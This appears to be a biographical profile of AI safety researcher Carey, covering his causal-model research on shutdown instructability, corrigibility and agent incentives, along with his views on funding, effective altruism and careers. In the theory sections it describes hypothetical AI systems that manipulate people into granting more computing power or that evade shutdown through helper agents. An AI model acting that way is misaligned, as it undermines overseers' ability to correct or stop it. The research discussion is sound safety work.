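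Carey and Everitt proved that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it passes Turner's test for every change in values and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant. This partly confirmed Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. The test doesn't require caution, so an indispensable agent can still pass it.

Sometimes an aligned agent has to follow instructions because it has no other way of knowing what to do. The paper proved this for a cautious agent that controls its own shutdown and doesn't always shut down. The agent must also recognise that shutdown might be better whenever the human requests it or is not vigilant. Such an agent obeys the shutdown requests it actually receives, but might not obey in situations that never arise. The result helps explain why CIRL can produce obedient systems.

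### Why corrigibility was not quite the target

Carey later described *Human Control* as arguing that corrigibility is "not exactly the right thing to be aiming for" to ensure good shutdown behaviour. A system could meet the original definition by Soares and his colleagues even if its user failed to notice that it was causing harm, or if shutdown had become disastrous. Vigilance covers the first case and caution covers the second.

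In other respects, corrigibility is stricter than safe shutdown. It forbids any attempt to manipulate people, whereas a shutdown instructable agent may manipulate them about matters other than shutdown if it does enough good to make up for it. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI system cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might still let it continue. Corrigibility also depends partly on what a system intends. Shutdown instructability depends only on what the system does and the consequences, so evaluators could test for it without access to the system's internals.

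The cancer example seems more worrying than the definition implies, because a system that manipulates people into giving it more resources is hardly under their control. The definition suits the narrow question of shutdown better than human control in general. Carey and Everitt called it a variant of corrigibility, and their theorem about non-obstruction supports the original reason for wanting corrigible systems.

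### Can an algorithm achieve it?

Carey and Everitt found that three earlier methods produce instructable or aligned agents only under strong assumptions. Utility indifference, which Carey had criticised in 2017, makes an agent plan as if nobody will ask it to shut down, so it may create helpers that ignore the request. Jessica Taylor's alternative, causal indifference, makes the agent prepare both for being asked and for not being asked, without trying to influence which happens. This agent keeps its ability to shut down but has no particular reason to keep the human informed. The third method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, produces a shutdown-aligned agent if, among other conditions, the agent learns exactly what the human values.

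They proposed a fourth method, which maximises any chosen objective subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. By definition, it finds a policy that meets these three conditions if one exists. They concede that it is not a satisfactory solution, because checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could tell the system to maximise it and would have little need for instructions.

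The definition is more useful as a standard for judging practical methods. AI systems that debate the merits of a plan might help an overseer stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects might make an agent more cautious. Carey and Everitt expected some of these methods to fall short of the definition, because it requires vigilance to be certain. Even if a system obeys, switching it off abruptly could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and might achieve nothing if it has delegated its work to other agents. This complicates Carey's 2017 proposal for a small, verifiable shutdown module, because its designers would first have to specify what counts as shutting down.

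### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, gave his view of the causal approach in an online question session in 2021. He thought it worthwhile to analyse systems' incentives before deploying them, and to get researchers to think about the question formally. But he was somewhat more excited about Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory, and he doubted that incentive diagrams could provide much assurance of safety.

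One of his doubts was that most useful systems will have some problematic control incentives, so developers could not simply reject every system that has one. Carey strongly agreed that removing them all was infeasible. His narrower aim was to prove, for particular variables such as a shutdown button or a person's values, either how to remove the incentive or why removal was impossible under realistic assumptions. He argued that a proof of impossibility would also be useful, because it could justify putting more resources into approaches based on learning. *Human Control* made some progress on the shutdown button by setting out what a safe system must do. It did not show how to build one without knowing the human's values, or prove that doing so was impossible.

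Christiano also thought that developers would need to know in detail how an agent responds to its incentives, and that they might no longer need a general framework once they knew this. Carey agreed that the diagrams were too coarse. He suggested that knowing that a particular decision causes a particular outcome would be more relevant to safety than knowing only that one variable affects another. The graphical test in *Agent Incentives* doesn't provide this more specific information, so the objection still applies to it.

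Finally, Christiano argued that the diagrams miss some important incentives. If one agent predicts the world and another optimises what the first predicts about its actions, the two together may have an incentive to manipulate the world, but he saw no easy way to express this in the framework. Carey was fairly confident that diagrams with several agents would handle such cases, and he later co-wrote a paper that combined causal models with game theory. He also agreed that an agent may systematically influence a variable that has no effect on its reward. His thesis defines impact incentives to cover such influence, whether it is a means to an end or a side effect.

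Carey conceded that the group had done little on safety itself over the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's doctorates. He expected that to remain a constraint, but hoped the group could spend more time on safety problems now that much of the framework was in place.

### Finding the agent

All of this assumes that someone has already identified the agent, its decisions and its goals. Other members of the working group tried to fill this gap in *Discovering Agents*. The paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its diagrams include nodes for ordinary variables and for the mechanisms behind them, such as the agent's policy and its utility function. A path from the utility function to the policy indicates an agent.

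In a comment on the paper, Carey agreed that the test works once a modeller has divided the variables in this way, but doubted that the paper showed how to divide up a physical system. The modeller must decide what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes it counts as a representation of the agent's influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. He suspected that such questions have no objectively right answer. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to identify them. He added that he had read the paper months earlier and might have some details wrong. He later counted it among the group's important results of 2023.

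### Who carries on the programme

Carey put the group at roughly four to eight full-time researchers around then, depending on how one counted students' part-time contributions. Its research continued without him as an author. In 2024, Jon Richens and Everitt showed that an agent must learn a causal model of the world to cope robustly with changes in its environment. The same year, Francis Rhys Ward and others, including Everitt, published a definition of intention that researchers can apply to the behaviour of language models. In 2025, the Causal Incentives Working Group's website directed prospective members to Everitt. That December, an unofficial outline of Google DeepMind's safety teams by g-leech (2025) listed the group under "AGI Safety & Alignment", alongside interpretability and research on human oversight.

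## Doctoral work, views on the field and the move to MATS

Carey began his doctorate in statistics at Oxford in 2020, while still working at FHI. His supervisor was Robin Evans, who studies what statistical models can reveal about cause and effect, including when some variables are hidden. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for his studies. Carey submitted his thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, in June 2024. It consists mainly of three papers: an extended version of *Agent Incentives*, *Human Control*, and a new paper on the value of information. Public sources do not show whether or when Oxford awarded the degree. The title page records only the submission, and his MATS profile mentions his research on causal models at Oxford but not a doctorate.

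### When an observation is worth having

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024), by Carey, Lee and Evans, is about which observations an agent needs to decide as well as possible. They call an observation material if the agent could do better on average with it than without it. Suppose an agent gets 1 for calling a coin toss correctly and 0 otherwise. It is always right if it sees the coin and right half the time if it doesn't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

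Sometimes the causal graph alone shows that an observation can't be material. If the coin affected the prize only by influencing the agent's call, the agent could ignore the coin and make whichever call led to the best prize. This matters for safety because the observation might be a correction from a human overseer. If no observation that carries the correction to the agent is material, the agent can ignore the correction and still perform optimally.

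Researchers already had a complete test for agents that remember everything relevant from earlier decisions, one that rules out materiality whenever the graph alone allows it. Carey and his co-authors studied agents that forget. Such an agent can use an earlier decision to record information it will later forget. Suppose it sees the coin and makes a first choice, then later has to call the coin while seeing only that choice. It can first choose whichever side the coin shows, copy that choice later, and win every time. If it couldn't see the first choice, it would win half the time, so that choice is material. If the agent only had to make the same choice twice, it wouldn't need to remember anything, because it could plan in advance to pick heads both times.

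In 2020 Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a test that covers forgetful agents, but nobody knew whether all its conditions were necessary. Carey and colleagues proved that one of them is necessary for a wide class of graphs. If every observation in the graph fails that condition, and every decision and observation bears on the outcome, then for any given observation they can construct a decision problem in which it is material.

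The difficulty is that the agent may get the same information another way. One of their constructions has two hidden random bits. At an early step the agent learns a position, first or second, and the bit at that position, but it can leave itself a note of only one bit. At the last step it must name a position and the bit there. If it can see the position again, it can use the note to store the bit and always succeed. If it can't, the note is too small to hold both the position and the bit, and the best success rate is 75%. With a single hidden bit, the note could have held the whole answer, and the later observation would have been worthless.

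In more complicated graphs the agent may still find a workaround, so it is still unknown whether the 2020 test is complete. In his thesis, Carey described the result as "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety.

### Limits of the incentive approach

Carey also acknowledged in the thesis that few researchers had tried to use incentive concepts in experiments. To stop a recommender system from manipulating its users, for example, designers need to know either how the system models the manipulation or how users' preferences would develop naturally. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that very robust agents must learn causal models, but Carey pointed out that real systems are not fully general. Any causal knowledge they have may be spread over millions of weights, where designers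 can't easily read or change it.

Another problem is measuring how strong an incentive is. Researchers cannot observe both what happened and what would have happened under a different decision, so they would have to make untestable assumptions or find new definitions. Carey recommended starting from a safety problem, such as keeping AI systems under control, and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

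### Causal structures that experiments cannot tell apart

Carey's next paper with Evans was on causal inference in general and was not part of the thesis. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) begins with three reasons why two things may be correlated. One may cause the other, a hidden factor may cause both, or the way researchers chose their sample may have created the correlation. For instance, obesity goes with higher mortality in the general population, but the relationship could be reversed among hospital patients, because underweight patients are often there with a serious disease.

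Experiments can distinguish some of these explanations. Suppose two coins always match in a dataset, either because a hidden device sets both or because someone discards every case in which they differ. If an experimenter sets the first coin to heads, the second will still show heads half the time if a device is responsible, but will show heads in every remaining case if someone is discarding mismatches.

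Other causal structures can't be told apart even by experiments. The paper introduces the selected-marginalized directed graph and proves that two structures share the same graph if and only if no experiment on the visible variables can distinguish them. Evans devised a similar graph for hidden variables in 2016, and the new version adds selection. Both graphs record which groups of variables share a hidden cause, because recording only pairs would lose information. One hidden cause common to three variables can produce any pattern among them, but three hidden causes, each shared by a different pair, cannot.

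Carey and colleagues gave rules that show that some structures cannot be told apart by observation alone, but they did not give a test that settles every case.

### Careers for experienced researchers

In 2024 Carey argued that AI safety had too few jobs for people with his experience. He was replying to *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, in which Adam Gleave (2024) argued that the field was short of research leads, people who can develop and evaluate research ideas, and that a doctorate was the best training for them. Carey agreed with most of this but found it hard to encourage people to become research leads when the options afterwards were so poor.

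Large funders mostly invited proposals on a few topics, such as mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, and the safety of current machine learning methods. Carey thought that following a funder's research direction somewhat defeated the purpose of being a research lead. Researchers might find no organisation working on related ideas. Universities expected people to move, teach a lot and accept much lower pay. Smaller funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund could take more than three months to decide, funded work for only a year at a time and, he said, did not answer emails asking why. A few people might get research posts at Open Philanthropy, but hardly any would have much autonomy.

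He proposed three remedies. First, Open Philanthropy should invite applications from researchers it might want to back as individuals, even if it was not excited by their research. Applicants would then at least learn whether they had a long-term future in the field. Second, the Long-Term Future Fund should decide faster, give realistic estimates of waiting times, answer emails about delays and offer multi-year grants. Third, someone should found an organisation like an academic department, which would hire research leads to pursue their own interests and provide offices, visas and help with grant applications.

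Carey had a personal stake in this. He said he was a research lead who was unimpressed by his options, and that a big part of him wanted to leave AI safety for a while. He had also waited four months for the Long-Term Future Fund, and knew a couple of other people with similar problems. This evidence of delays was anecdotal, and he had asked for better data in earlier comments, from around the start of 2024. When someone suggested publishing figures on applications from the last 30 days, he pointed out that these would leave out everyone who had waited longer. He wanted figures for applications at least three months old, showing how many still had no answer and how long the slowest decisions took.

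A participant in the 2024 discussion, whose own organisation specialised in engineering-heavy experiments, also wanted a new organisation to support a wider range of research, and offered to advise anyone who set one up. Neither funder appears to have responded publicly to the three proposals. Open Philanthropy's later call for technical safety research, *TAIS RFP* (2025), listed 21 areas, some of them theoretical. This range was broader than Carey had described, but applicants still had to fit the funder's list, and Open Philanthropy said it had a high bar for funding some of the areas.

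### Frontier labs and duplicated work

Around January 2025, Carey commented on a post that weighed the altruistic reasons for and against doing safety research at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. He thought people did this mainly because labs offered more money and status, and he wanted them to recognize that. He still considered it a reasonable choice on altruistic grounds alone.

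Carey found it harder to justify doing or funding the same kinds of safety work outside the labs. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks as work inside them. Many others are already doing it, it can make AI companies look safer than they are, and it may speed up AI development. Outside researchers may also benefit from the labs' success through industry grants. He conceded that the work could lead to a lab job later. With so much funding available, he thought it was a pretty good option for the researchers themselves, but he was unsure that it did much good.

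He offered no evidence about how researchers choose their jobs, so his claim about money and status rests on his impression of the field. His argument about duplication is stronger, but repeating a lab's safety tests can still be useful when an outside team does it, because the lab does not employ that team.

### Effective altruism after FTX

Carey also criticized effective altruism, the movement that had brought him into AI safety. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run largely by effective altruists, collapsed in November 2022 after a fraud that he estimated at about $10 billion. He drafted *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* (Carey, 2023) in February 2023 and published it later that year.

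In the essay, Carey connected the scandal to attitudes he called "risky beneficentrism", including a large appetite for risk, a readiness to act alone, and a willingness to break social norms for the greater good while neglecting indirect harms. He thought these attitudes had made warning signs such as FTX's lax governance look like the marks of an ambitious altruistic project. He also criticised the movement's institutions. CEA had reported a great year because its metrics were up, and for almost a year people from FTX's charitable foundation held 40% of the seats on the UK board of CEA's parent charity.

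Carey did not want to wind effective altruism down, but he no longer thought it made much sense to recruit people to AI safety through a general movement for doing good. Growing AI capabilities and popular books had made the risks easier to explain directly. He expected effective altruism to grow more slowly or shrink, and perhaps eventually to give way to separate professional communities for AI safety, global health and other causes. He admitted that an AI safety community could develop the same faults, because people who believe that extinction is at stake can justify extreme actions, but he thought a fresh start would at least be a chance to change the culture.

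The main objection was to his claim that effective altruism had suffered a "reputational collapse". David Moss, who had worked on a survey of the community with CEA, said that morale had fallen only modestly and that the general public, including students at elite US universities, had hardly reacted. Carey replied that the half-point fall in satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, was larger than it looked because most answers clustered around seven. In the same survey, 39% of respondents wanted the community to look very different and 31% had substantially lost trust in its leaders. The survey also missed people who had already left. Moss later published more data showing clear deterioration on several measures. This supports Carey's view that the damage was serious, though "collapse" was probably too strong.

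Carey and his critics also disagreed about whether the movement was unusually prone to fraud. He estimated that effective altruists made up about one in a million of the world's people but accounted for a tenth of history's worst frauds, 100,000 times their share of the population. One commenter answered that the size of a fraud depends mostly on luck, and that the movement had produced one large corporate fraud while finance produced at least a dozen every year. Another estimated that 1–2% of the start-ups backed by Y Combinator commit substantial fraud. Founders are a fairer comparison than the world's population, since few people control a company large enough to defraud on this scale, and the rate is hard to estimate from a single case.

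Others doubted that separate communities would behave better. One recalled that animal advocacy had serious problems with bad actors before effective altruists arrived, and credited them with improving the field, partly by making funding depend on charities' personnel policies. Carey offered mid-sized companies as a counterexample, saying they rarely turn into cults or leave junior staff in vulnerable positions. He thought movements were more dangerous because they attract young idealists and use social pressure to motivate them.

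### Advice to a medic

In 2026 a medic who was interested in interpretability asked Carey whether to move into AI. Carey replied that he was very happy to have made the change, but it was a complicated decision. He said AI research was far more interesting than being a doctor, and the hours were somewhat better. However, the medic would lose a couple of years of seniority and have less job security, and might have to move to the US or the UK for the best jobs. Results also varied much more than in medicine and depended heavily on programming and problem-solving ability.

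If the medic wanted to switch, Carey thought it best to do so early. The quickest route was to leave medicine once accepted for a full-time computer science degree or a job in AI. A more cautious route was to reach a "save-point" first, such as the end of the medical degree or internship. But Carey knew of nobody who had gone back to medicine after working in AI safety or effective altruism, so he suspected the extra training might be wasted. This is weak evidence, because people who went back would be less likely to stay in touch with him. He also warned against a neuroscience doctorate with laboratory work, which would move the medic towards interpretability only slowly and "diagonally". Studying the interpretability of medical AI would make better use of the medic's background.

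Carey added that the most interesting and useful jobs within reach were often adjacent to research, such as research manager or policy adviser.

### Optiver and MATS

After Oxford, Carey did quantitative research at Optiver, a financial trading firm. He then returned to AI safety as a research manager at MATS. His MATS profile gives no dates for either job, but he was at MATS by July 2026.

The training programme MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, according to its co-founder Ryan Kidd. Its first full run, in summer 2022, had 31 scholars and seven mentors from organisations including OpenAI and MIRI. The scholars spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, doing independent research guided by their mentors. By 2026 the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, was calling MATS the world's largest source of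 new AI safety researchers.

Research managers and mentors both support the scholars. On the MATS website, one research manager in London describes the work as helping scholars make the most of their research, whether that leads to publications or a new company. Carey lists his interests on the site as AI safety theory and measuring AI progress.
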